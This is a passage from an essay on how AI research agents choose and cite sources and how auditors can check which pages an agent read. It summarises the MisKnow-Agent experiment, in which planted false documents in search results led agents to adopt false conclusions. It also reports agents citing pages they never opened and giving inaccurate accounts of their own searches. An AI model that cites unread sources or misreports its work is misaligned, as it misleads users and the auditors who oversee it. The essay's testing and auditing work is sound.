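Other developers have written stricter instructions. The prompt in *DUET* (2026) tells an agent to use a secondary source only if it can't retrieve the primary one, and then to name the secondary source and treat it as less certain. The agent may call a figure "confirmed" only if it read the figure in the primary text. Because a company's earnings press release often contains its full financial statements, the prompt also tells the agent to recheck the pages it already has before relying on someone else's summary.

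### What kinds of pages do models cite?

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten chat models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycle repair. The prompt included no preference for any kind of source. The researchers then tried to download every cited page but reached only 58% of the addresses, which left 761,495 citations to assess.

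Blogs and social media accounted for 29% of these citations and company websites for 21%. Official institutions, including governments, nonprofits and universities, made up 17.5%, and research papers only 9%. The rest were news, wikis and forums. Amani and colleagues also found that chat models tend to cite popular sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that 9% of citations went to news sources in an older dataset of more than 366,000 citations by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models.

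Seo and colleagues judged whether a source was suitable using a table that scores each kind of publisher from 1 to 5 in each of ten subjects. For example, a forum scores 1 for medicine but 5 for programming. A panel of 100 specialists rated the same combinations and mostly agreed with the table. A citation failed if it scored 1 or 2, and 27.1% of citations failed.

The failure rate was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. But three of the six kinds of publisher fail automatically in medicine and law, while none do in shopping, travel and everyday topics. A model that cited the same mix of publishers everywhere would therefore do worse on medical questions, so the higher failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models chose more carelessly when the stakes were high.

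The table also uses the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question, so a cooking blog cited in answer to a medical question could count as a suitable source on everyday life.

None of these numbers measure the share of primary sources, because they are based on a table of publishers, and classifying a page as primary or secondary requires comparing it with the particular claim. A health agency's fact sheet that summarises other people's trials gets the top score, although it is a secondary source on what the trials found. A drug company's press release scores 2, even when it is the primary source for what the company announced. A review article and an original trial report get the same score.

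Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds because their crawler failed most often on forums and blogs. I doubt this holds for suitability. Forums fail that test only in medicine, law and finance, and the crawler also missed about a third of government and academic pages, which would mostly have passed.

### Does the model or the search tool make the choice?

GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8% of its citations, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 32% from blogs. Models from the same company had similar results, and differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability.

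Seo and colleagues think the search tools explain most of this, since a model can only cite what the search returns. That is plausible, but two models from one company probably also share much of their training. GPT-5 mini failed about six points more often than GPT-5, so the model evidently has some effect. To separate the effect of the model from that of the search tool, researchers would have to give different models the same search results, which Seo and colleagues couldn't do with commercial systems.

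The prompts for the Claude models in this test contained no advice on source quality, so the results don't show whether Anthropic's fix to its Research agent worked.

Better sources also didn't come with better citation support. About 42% of GPT-5's citations did not support the sentence beside them, compared with 12% of Claude Haiku's. Seo and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between source quality and citation support. But they used a different method for each company to extract the text they checked. For OpenAI, they took the two sentences before each link, which can include material the link was never meant to cover. For Anthropic, they used the "cited_text" field, which holds an extract from the source itself. If they compared that extract with the page it came from, they would nearly always find it supported. The trade-off may therefore be weaker than their results suggest.

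The choice of source can matter even when the answer is right. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

### Originals and copies of news articles

If the question is what a newspaper reported, the newspaper's own article is the primary source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers had picked excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results.

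The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% of its queries and Grok 3 on 94%.

Some tools found the right article but linked to a copy. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten Tribune articles, and the free version cited an unofficial copy of another. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. In an earlier test, Columbia Journalism Review found ChatGPT linking to a website that had plagiarised an entire New York Times article. The 2025 article gives no overall count of copies, so it doesn't establish how common they were.

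An authorised copy of a news article, such as one on Yahoo News, usually has the same text as the original, so a reader can still check a quotation against it. But the reader may miss later corrections or credit the wrong newsroom. If an agent cites both the copy and the original, the article can also be mistaken for two sources.

The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people use a search tool to identify an excerpt they already have. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested. Later studies have mostly tested other things. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately six chatbots answered 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) at McGill University tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. The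 Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) is about chatbots that answer questions on breaking news without searching.

### Does a source that looks authoritative mislead agents?

A page can look like a better source than it is. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, checked 168 answers about US elections from seven chatbots in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48% of the answers cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had political backers. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

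Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested the effect of appearances more directly with a system called MisKnow-Agent. For each of 100 research tasks, a model wrote documents that supported a specific false conclusion. The documents varied in style and in the standing of the institution that had supposedly published them. The researchers placed them among the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models, and published nothing on the real web. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it just mentioned it.

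No report adopted a false conclusion without these documents, but 54.7% did with a single one. The table gives the results with three documents per task. The "high standing" and "research paper" rows are the same condition because the researchers varied one feature at a time.

| Apparent source | Open agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Institution of high standing | 61.0% | 54% |
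| Institution of medium standing | 57.7% | 46% |
| Institution of low standing | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

A document's standing had a much larger effect on Gemini than on the open agents. The comparison is imperfect because Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Gemini's search results. They gave it the documents as local files instead, and an agent might reasonably trust a user's files more than a random web page.

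Preferring research papers is usually sensible, since a paper is often the primary source for a scientific finding. But these agents evidently favored documents that looked like papers without confirming that the research was real. All three models behind the open agents had classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check it with a search tool. They could detect the problem, but often missed it when the document came up during a longer task.

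The open agents adopted the false conclusion in about 65% of reports, whether the documents appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results. Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report, compared with about 40% when they arrived at the start of its work.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told DeerFlow to treat retrieved information as unverified until corroborated, and to support important claims with primary sources or independent evidence. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%, so asking for better sources helps but is far from a complete solution.

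### Five articles from one press release

By the historians' rule on independent witnesses, five news articles based on one press release count as a single source.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this rule into instructions for a model judge. For each source an agent cites, the judge must identify where the support for the claim ultimately comes from, which the paper calls the "evidence root". Two articles have the same root if one republishes or merely paraphrases the other, or if both rely on the same press release or newswire. Different channels of one organisation count as a single root, as do repeated queries to one dataset. An article stating that "multiple outlets report" something adds no new root.

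By the same reasoning, an agent in the invented drug example wouldn't get independent confirmation by opening the trial report as well as the press release, because both describe the same patients and data. That confirmation would have to come from another trial.

There seems to be no published test of whether agents that do their own searching notice when several articles are based on the same press release. The evidence-root instructions can show that an agent's sources aren't independent, but not whether the agent noticed.

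The nearest experiment, *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), tested models as judges. The models read reports from invented outlets about invented people and decided whether a claim was true. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, even when a note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account and sometimes answered that it couldn't determine the truth. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could not raise that rate much.

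An agent on the web has a harder job than these judges, because nobody attaches a note about where the articles came from. To find out, it would have to compare their wording and dates, look for a named source, and find the press release. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro's good result shows only that it can use this information when someone else supplies it.

In the MisKnow-Agent results, the open agents' adoption rate hardly changed as the number of false documents grew from one to five, apparently because one was often enough. Gemini Deep Research's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then levelled off. Gemini may have treated the extra documents as corroboration, or they may just have been harder to overlook. The documents weren't copies of one another, so their common origin was less obvious than it would be with five rewritten press releases.

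A direct test would give an agent five articles that report the same figure. In one version, all five articles would take the figure from a press release that the agent could find. In the other, five reporters would have obtained it separately. An agent that understood the difference should express less confidence in the first version, or at least tell the reader that the press release is the only source.

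### Obstacles outside the model

An agent may cite a later account because it can't open the original. Many publishers put articles behind paywalls. Others use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, or block them outright. The agent in *VeriTrace* (2026) is built to follow these requests and not to go behind paywalls or logins, so it can't open some primary documents.

The crawler in *Verified Misguidance* gives a rough idea of which sites are hardest to reach.

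| Kind of site | Addresses the crawler could not retrieve |
|---|---|
| Forums and question-and-answer sites | 68% |
| Social media and blogs | 55% |
| Academic sites | 37% |
| Government and nonprofit sites | 33% |
| Commercial and other sites | 29% |
| News sites | 20% |

Nearly half the failures came from sites that blocked automated visitors or needed JavaScript to display their text. Another quarter involved PDF and Office files, which are common formats for trial reports, court judgments and government studies. An agent with the same limitations would often open a news story about a judgment more easily than the judgment itself. Scanned documents are harder still, because a scan is a picture of a page, with no text until software recognises the letters.

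These rates are for one research crawler, and commercial agents can do better. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, reads PDFs. The rate for news sites is inflated, though, because the crawler generally counted a page as retrieved if it returned at least 50 characters of text, and the opening paragraph of a paywalled article would easily meet that threshold.

AI answers can include an article's contents even when its publisher blocks the AI's crawler. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, and ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy instead. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. Columbia Journalism Review suspects that Perplexity ignored some publishers' requests, but says chatbots could also have found the material through other publications. An agent that could read only the copy should cite the copy and name the original, much as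 human writers do under APA style.

Licensing deals can give AI companies direct access to articles, but access doesn't guarantee correct citations. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a deal with OpenAI, but in the 2025 test ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper. Microsoft's Copilot was allowed to visit all 20 publishers' sites and declined more questions than it answered.

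More recent figures suggest that deals with AI companies may affect which publishers get cited. In June 2026, news pages from publishers with OpenAI deals received an average of 10.2 ChatGPT citations each, compared with 6.9 for other publishers, according to *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' platforms. OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers that ChatGPT would have cited often anyway.

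### When a secondary source is the better choice

The best source depends on the question. If a user asks what one trial of a heart-failure drug found, the agent should open the trial report. If the user asks whether such drugs work, a systematic review that combines all the trials is usually better, because a single trial may have had an unusual result. An agent that insisted on primary sources might pick one trial and ignore the others.

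Programming is another exception. The table in *Verified Misguidance* scores forums such as Stack Overflow higher than official documentation, because the documentation can lag behind how people use the software. In law, the text of a statute may be a poor guide to how courts apply it, and a good commentary lists the cases that matter.

The amount an agent will read also affects the choice. If its fetch tool cuts off a 300-page judgment before the court reaches its conclusion, the court's two-page summary is probably safer. But even respected reviews can leave out the evidence against a claim, as Greenberg's study of the muscle-disease literature showed. An agent can start from the review and then open the original studies for the figures its conclusion depends on.

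## How can an auditor check what an agent consulted?

If an agent cites a clinical trial that it found through a review article, its trace can show whether it opened the trial report or only the review. Most readers don't have the trace, so they can check whether the cited pages exist and support the claims, but they can't tell which text the agent had when it wrote those claims.

An auditor who does have the trace can work through seven steps.

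| Step | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick the claims the conclusion depends on | Each one has a citation to check | The conclusion rests partly on an uncited claim |
| 2. Normalise the cited addresses | The page exists under an address the auditor can match | The link is wrong or dead, though the agent may have had a real source |
| 3. Match them against the trace | The agent requested the page and got something back | The model had only a search result, another page or its training to go on |
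| 4. Recover the text the model received | The auditor knows what the model could have read | Nobody can say whether the relevant passage reached the model |
| 5. Locate the supporting passage | The page supports the claim and, if the passage is in the recovered text, the model had it | The citation doesn't support the claim, whatever the agent opened |
| 6. Follow the passage to its own source | The page is the original or reports it accurately | The claim repeats a later account that the original doesn't bear out |
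| 7. Rerun the agent without the page | The claim disappears, so it probably depended on the page | The model had another route to the claim |

Readers who have only the report can do steps 1, 2 and 6, and the part of step 5 that checks whether the page supports the claim. Steps 3 and 4 require the trace, and step 7 requires control over what the agent can find.

### Choosing claims and cleaning up addresses

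The auditor can find the claims that matter by crossing out one sentence at a time and asking whether the conclusion would still follow. In a report on the invented heart-failure drug, the conclusion would not follow without the 30 percent figure, but it would still follow without the number of hospitals in the trial. The auditor should copy each claim with its hedges and conditions.

Normalising addresses means reducing the different addresses of one page to a single form. Singha Roy and colleagues removed tracking codes and trailing slashes. An auditor may also have to follow redirects and resolve DOIs, the permanent identifiers that forward a reader to a publisher's page. If the auditor doesn't match the address the agent opened to the one it cited, the cited page will look unopened.

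If an auditor merges too many addresses, an agent that opened only a preprint's abstract page can be counted as having opened the PDF it cites. The auditor can avoid this by matching on the merged address and also recording which version the agent opened.

### What the providers record

Matching is only as good as the trace, and the providers' interfaces for developers record different things.

| Record | OpenAI's search tool | Anthropic's search and fetch tools |
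|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually | Yes |
| Page openings | Yes, for reasoning models | Yes, as fetches |
| Searches within a page | Yes, for reasoning models | No separate action |
| Text of search results | Yes | Encrypted |
| Text of opened pages | Yes, mixed in with search results | Yes |

According to *Web search*, OpenAI's manual for its search tool, developers who want the full list of retrieved addresses must ask for it when they send the request. The list can also include live feeds for sports, weather and finance. An older interface, Chat Completions, can't supply the list.

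The manual mentions an option for inspecting raw results, but only for images. Singha Roy and colleagues evidently obtained the text as well, since they measured the length of Luna's snippets. An auditor also needs that text to count how often the agent opened a page, because the logged actions leave out most page openings.

When a fetch fails, Anthropic's interface still returns a success status and puts the error code inside the response, according to the company's manual for the fetch tool. An auditor who counts requests or trusts the status will therefore credit the agent with pages it never received. The tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or an earlier search result, so a successful fetch is good evidence that the model didn't make up the address.

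Developers can also remove searches from the record. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a setting that drops some searches and their results from the response once the model's code has processed them. The default is to keep everything, but an auditor who receives a log from someone else should ask about this setting before concluding that the agent didn't search.

Google's Deep Research agent is harder to audit. When Singha Roy and colleagues used it, they got back only the report and its links. The agent can normally search, read web pages and run code, according to *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API*. The sample code for planning a project in Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* reads the agent's proposed plan from the last item in a list called "steps", and also requests summaries of the model's thoughts. A finished run may have a similar list that describes the agent's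 work, so an auditor should look for one. A model writes the thought summaries, so they can't replace a log of which pages the agent opened.

These interfaces are for developers, and users of the finished products usually get less information. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues report in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) that neither Perplexity's Comet browser nor OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas exposes a record of the agent's actions.

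The KNOWS benchmark checks agents' browsing histories. Its 110 tasks ask agents to research a topic on the live web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. A model may have picked up the facts in training, so the evaluation program downloads every page the agent visited and checks whether the information in the finished work could have come from those pages. If the task calls for links to sources, the program also checks that those links appear in the browsing history. About two thirds of the tasks include at least one check of this kind. The researchers had to do the checks by hand for Comet, which had the highest scores of any system.

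The KNOWS check rules out answers that appear on none of the visited pages, but it can miss a wrong citation. If an agent visits two pages, takes a fact from one and links to the other, both the fact and the link can pass.

### Recovering the text the model received

A page opening shows only that the agent requested a page, so the auditor also has to check what text the agent received. With Anthropic's search tool, the only readable text from a search result is a quotation of up to 150 characters beside each citation, about a quarter of the length of Luna's median snippet.

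An example in Anthropic's manual shows how little an auditor can establish this way. The model's answer gives Claude Shannon's date of birth and says he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. It cites Wikipedia, but the quotation contains only his dates and a list of his professions, and breaks off before mentioning any place. The birthplace may well have been in the encrypted text, but it could also have come from the model's training, and the auditor cannot tell which from the response.

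An agent's log may include search results that the model never read. In versions of the search tool since February 2026, Claude by default writes code that filters the results and passes on only what seems relevant. Anthropic notes that the model reads this code's output instead of the unfiltered results, so an auditor has to check that output. The same applies when code filters a fetched page or a helper model summarises pages first.

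Developers can switch off the filtering before a run. That makes the audit simpler, but the agent then receives different text than it would in normal use.

When an agent fetches a page directly, Anthropic's fetch tool returns the text and the time of retrieval. The auditor should work from this saved text, since the live page may have changed. The tool sometimes returns a stored copy, so the agent may have received an out-of-date version. If nobody saved the text, the next best source is an archived copy from around the time of retrieval.

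### Finding the passage

The auditor should look for the supporting passage in the recovered text first and then in the full page. If it is in the recovered text, the model had the passage in its context and, in that limited sense, had read the source for that claim. If it is only in the full page, the citation is correct but the model hadn't read the passage. If it is in neither, the source doesn't support the claim.

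An auditor can start quickly by searching for a number or an unusual word. Singha Roy and colleagues told their evidence-gathering model to go through the whole document, copy quotations exactly, use no outside knowledge, and return an empty list rather than stretch weak evidence. These instructions would also suit a human auditor. Auditors could also copy the second pass, which looks for anything that limits the claim, because someone who stops at the first supporting sentence can miss a table further down that contradicts it.

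*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) has a good way to handle cited pages that won't open. The study ran 16 models on 100 search tasks through a shared program that saved every search, page and tool failure in order. A model judge then checked the answers against the cited pages alone. If every page cited for an answer was inaccessible because of a timeout, a block or a similar fault, the judge marked the answer "unverifiable" instead of wrong. Missing or invented links still counted as wrong.

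This produces a lower and an upper score. If a task requires *N* answers, and the judge finds *C* of the agent's answers correct and *U* unverifiable, then

$$\text{lower} = \frac{\min(C, N)}{N} \qquad \text{upper} = \frac{\min(C + U, N)}{N}$$

If a task requires five answers, and three are correct and one is unverifiable, the agent scores between 60% and 80%. An auditor can report citation support as a range in the same way, so that paywalled sources are neither counted as errors nor left out. People who reviewed 946 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 94.5% of them.

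Liu and colleagues also searched the saved record for material related to each wrong answer. This can show that an agent had the correct information and still answered incorrectly. The search doesn't identify the agent's first mistake, because the agent may have correctly interpreted a page that contradicts its final answer.

After finding the passage, the auditor checks where its author got the information. If a news story attributes the 30 percent figure to a press release, the auditor opens the press release, and then the trial report. The agent may have accurately described a news story that misreports the trial. In that case, the agent's report represents its source fairly if it attributes the figure to the news story, but not if it presents the figure as the trial's finding.

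### Rerunning the agent without the page

An auditor can test whether a page influenced a claim by removing the page and running the agent again. An easy but rough way to do this is to block the page's website in the provider's search tool. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 websites, and Anthropic lets them block a website or one section of it. But blocking a whole site also removes its other pages, and leaves any copies on other sites available. An auditor who has the saved search results can instead delete only that page and its copies, then have the model write the answer again.

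One rerun is weak evidence, because a commercial agent's citations change from run to run even when nothing else does. If a claim appears in all three runs with the page and in none of three runs without it, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.1, which most researchers would consider too weak. If the claim appears in nine of ten runs with the page and two of ten without it, the p-value is about 0.005. Testing one claim this way takes 20 runs, so it makes sense only for the few claims that matter most. OpenAI's tool can also restrict searches to stored pages, which should reduce differences caused by changes on the live web.

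### Did the agent read past the abstract?

A trace may show that a whole paper reached the model, but not whether the model used anything after the abstract. An auditor can test this directly.

An auditor can ask the agent questions that only the body of a document answers, such as how many patients dropped out of one group in a trial. The auditor first has to confirm that the answer isn't in the abstract or on another page, and that the model can't give it with its tools switched off. A correct answer then shows that text from the body reached the model, but not necessarily the whole body, since an agent that searched the page for "dropped out" might receive only the lines around the match. A wrong answer could mean that the agent never opened the document, that the tool cut the text off too early, or that the model misread it. The auditor can usually distinguish a misreading from the other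 two by checking the trace.

An auditor can run a harder test with documents whose body qualifies the abstract. The abstract might report that a drug reduced admissions by 30 percent, while a table in the results shows that only patients who had already had a heart attack benefited. The auditor's question doesn't mention heart attacks, so the agent has to find the restriction on its own.

An agent that leaves out a detail found only in a document's table may still have read the table and considered the detail unimportant. The auditor can therefore write two versions of each document with the same title and abstract, but with a table that shows a benefit for all patients in one version and for only some in the other. If the agent's claims are equally confident for both versions across many documents and repeated runs, the change in the table had no detectable effect. If the claims are narrower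 when the table is less favourable, information from the table must have reached the answer.

Both tests need documents that the model can't know from training, so the auditor would have to write new ones or alter existing ones. Publishing false trial reports on the web would be irresponsible, but the auditor can add them privately to the agent's search results, as Zhu, Li and colleagues did with the misleading documents in MisKnow-Agent.

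No published study seems to have used either test to distinguish research agents that read full sources from those that read only snippets. The closest are the experiment that gave Luna and Sonnet 5 full documents and Chaganti's experiment with longer extracts, but neither isolated the effect of the body text. The history check in KNOWS can catch an answer that came from memory, but an agent that took everything from the first paragraph of each page would still pass it.

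### Why asking the agent isn't enough

An agent's own account of which sources it read may be unreliable, although asking for one would be a much easier check. The model generates this account just as it generates the report, and may have nothing solid to base it on. In systems that condense their history into notes, the record of which pages the agent opened may no longer be in the context when the model writes the report. The model can then do little more than infer what it read from the notes and links.

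The answer can be wrong even if the full history is available. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) cites research showing that models' explanations, even those of highly capable models, may not reflect how they reached their answers. In its example, a shopping agent's summary describes how it found a product that met every condition, but the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed another product that qualified. The user could discover this only by checking what the agent did, and a plausible explanation may make people check less.

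A small test project, *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, is meant to compare a model's account of its search with the interface's record. One script asks an OpenAI search model how many sources it consulted and how thorough its search was. Another takes the source list and the record of tool use directly from the interface. If the model reports 12 sources and the interface lists one, the project counts the difference as a finding. The comparison is useful, but the two scripts use different OpenAI interfaces, so they record separate runs, and the model may have consulted more sources in one than in the other. A better test would question the model at the end of the same run that produced the auditor's log.

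An auditor can also break the tools on purpose. Suppose the fetch tool returns an error for every page, and the user asks for a table from the middle of a report. A reliable agent would say it couldn't open the document. An agent that produces the table anyway, with a link, has made a false statement about its source, and the auditor can prove this from the log. The auditor should also run the task with the tools working, because an agent that always says it couldn't open the page would pass the first version. Passing both versions shows that the agent reports complete failures honestly, but not that it would mention a less obvious problem, such as a page missing its second half.

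Having a second agent review the report doesn't solve the problem. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer. Such reviewers can confirm that the report is consistent with the notes, but they miss mistakes already in the notes.

### Recording the evidence for each claim

Rasheed and colleagues argue that logs of an agent's actions are not enough for an audit. A log can record every query, every retrieved paper and all the code the agent ran, but the auditor still has to work out which passage was supposed to support which sentence. W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording which people, programs and files produced a result, has the same limitation. It helps someone repeat a process but doesn't help them judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence.

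They propose that agents keep a searchable graph that connects each claim to specific evidence and states the relationship between them. For the claim that the invented drug reduced admissions by 30 percent, the graph might link to the press release as support and to a table in the trial report as conflicting evidence. The agent would check these links while writing, not after publication. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

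- Provenance coverage: how many of the claims have a recorded link to evidence.
- Provenance soundness: whether the evidence really supports the claims it is linked to.
- Contradiction transparency: whether the report discloses conflicting evidence.
- Audit effort: how much work it takes to check a claim.

Audit effort is the most unusual of the four and possibly the most useful, because a report can have a correct link for every sentence and still take days to check. A link to a 300-page judgment supports a sentence as well as a link to the relevant paragraph, but few readers will search the judgment for that paragraph.

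The proposal has a weakness if the writing model fills in the graph itself. A model that can add a suitable citation after writing a claim can add a suitable passage too, so the graph would only be the agent's own account of what it consulted. The harness could avoid part of this problem by automatically logging which text reached the model and when. A person or a separate model would still have to judge whether that text supports the claim, and neither the graph nor the log would prove that the text influenced the claim.

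### HANSEL and its user study

Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a program for checking web agents that do everyday tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. They reviewed 96 traces by hand and found that the agents took about 12 steps and visited five pages per task on average, but only about two of those pages were needed to verify the answer.

HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to pick the important pages from the trace. It then reopens them in a live browser, repeats the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the evidence in red. In the apartment example, a user can see that the agent searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit and correct the location on the same page. An ordinary link might have opened the site without the agent's settings, hiding the mistake.

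HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had labeled relevant, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant by the same labels. Of the 532 highlighted extracts, 84% were visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the others were pieces of reasoning that GPT-5.4 had misidentified as page content, so even an auditing tool can present a model's words as a source.

Zhang and colleagues then had 14 people check eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that showed the answer and its source links. In both, participants could see a step-by-step record of the agent's actions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the correct answer.

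| Result | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions, when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions, when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

HANSEL clearly saved time, but the improvement in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that it raised participants' confidence was much stronger. Even with HANSEL, participants failed to submit the correct answer in about a third of the cases where the agent was wrong. Some used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, then accepted its answer without checking closely whether those steps were right. An auditor could easily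 make the same mistake with a research report by confirming that the agent opened a page without reading the page themselves.

The tasks had short, definite answers, and a long report with hundreds of citations would be much harder to display in this way. HANSEL also selects pages because they seem relevant to the answer, which doesn't prove that the agent relied on them. It is more informative when it finds no evidence pages, because the user then knows that the answer still needs checking. In one trace, an agent that was asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest a museum in Philadelphia noted that it was answering from "domain knowledge".

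### An invented audit

In a hypothetical audit, an agent has written a report with 200 citations on whether a new heart-failure drug keeps patients out of hospital. The report's conclusion depends on four of those citations. The auditor picks 30 of the 200 at random, normalises their URLs, matches them by hand against the trace, and finds that the agent never opened 24 of them.

The best estimate for the whole report is therefore that the agent left 80% of its cited pages unopened. A different sample would have given a somewhat different figure, so the auditor also calculates a 95% Wilson interval. This contains every true rate for which a result of 24 out of 30 would be no more than 1.96 standard errors from what one would expect. With a sample of *n* = 30, an observed rate of *p̂* = 0.8 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

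$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.864 \pm 0.157}{1.128}$$

or about 63% to 90%. The simpler textbook formula gives 66% to 94%, but it breaks down at the extremes. If the agent had opened none of the 30 pages, that formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the sample had removed all doubt. The Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

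The auditor can say with some confidence that the agent left most of its cited pages unopened in this report. The interval doesn't cover the agent's other reports, even on similar questions. Luna's page openings were concentrated in 20 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, so an auditor who picked one of those would have been badly misled about the rest. To learn about the agent in general, the auditor would also need a random sample of reports.

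To estimate how many claims the cited pages support, the auditor would also have to read the pages for the same 30 citations, because the 80% isn't an error rate.

None of this settles whether the report's conclusion is sound. A random sample of 30 has about a 52% chance of missing all four of the citations that the conclusion depends on:

$$\frac{170}{200} \times \frac{169}{199} \times \frac{168}{198} \times \frac{167}{197} \approx 0.52$$

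The auditor therefore checks those four separately. For three of them, the agent opened the page, and the text that the model received contains the supporting passage. The fourth, a 30 percent reduction in hospital admissions, links to the trial report. According to the trace, the agent never opened that report and had only its title and a snippet from the manufacturer's press release. The auditor opens the report and finds a reduction of 11 percent for patients overall, and 30 percent only for those who had already had a heart attack. The conclusion would have to change even if the other 199 citations were perfect.

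One failure among these four citations doesn't show that a quarter of the report's citations are wrong, because the auditor chose them for their importance, and an agent may search more or less carefully for its main claims than for background details. If all four had passed, the evidence for the conclusion would have held up, even though the agent probably didn't open most of the pages it cited.
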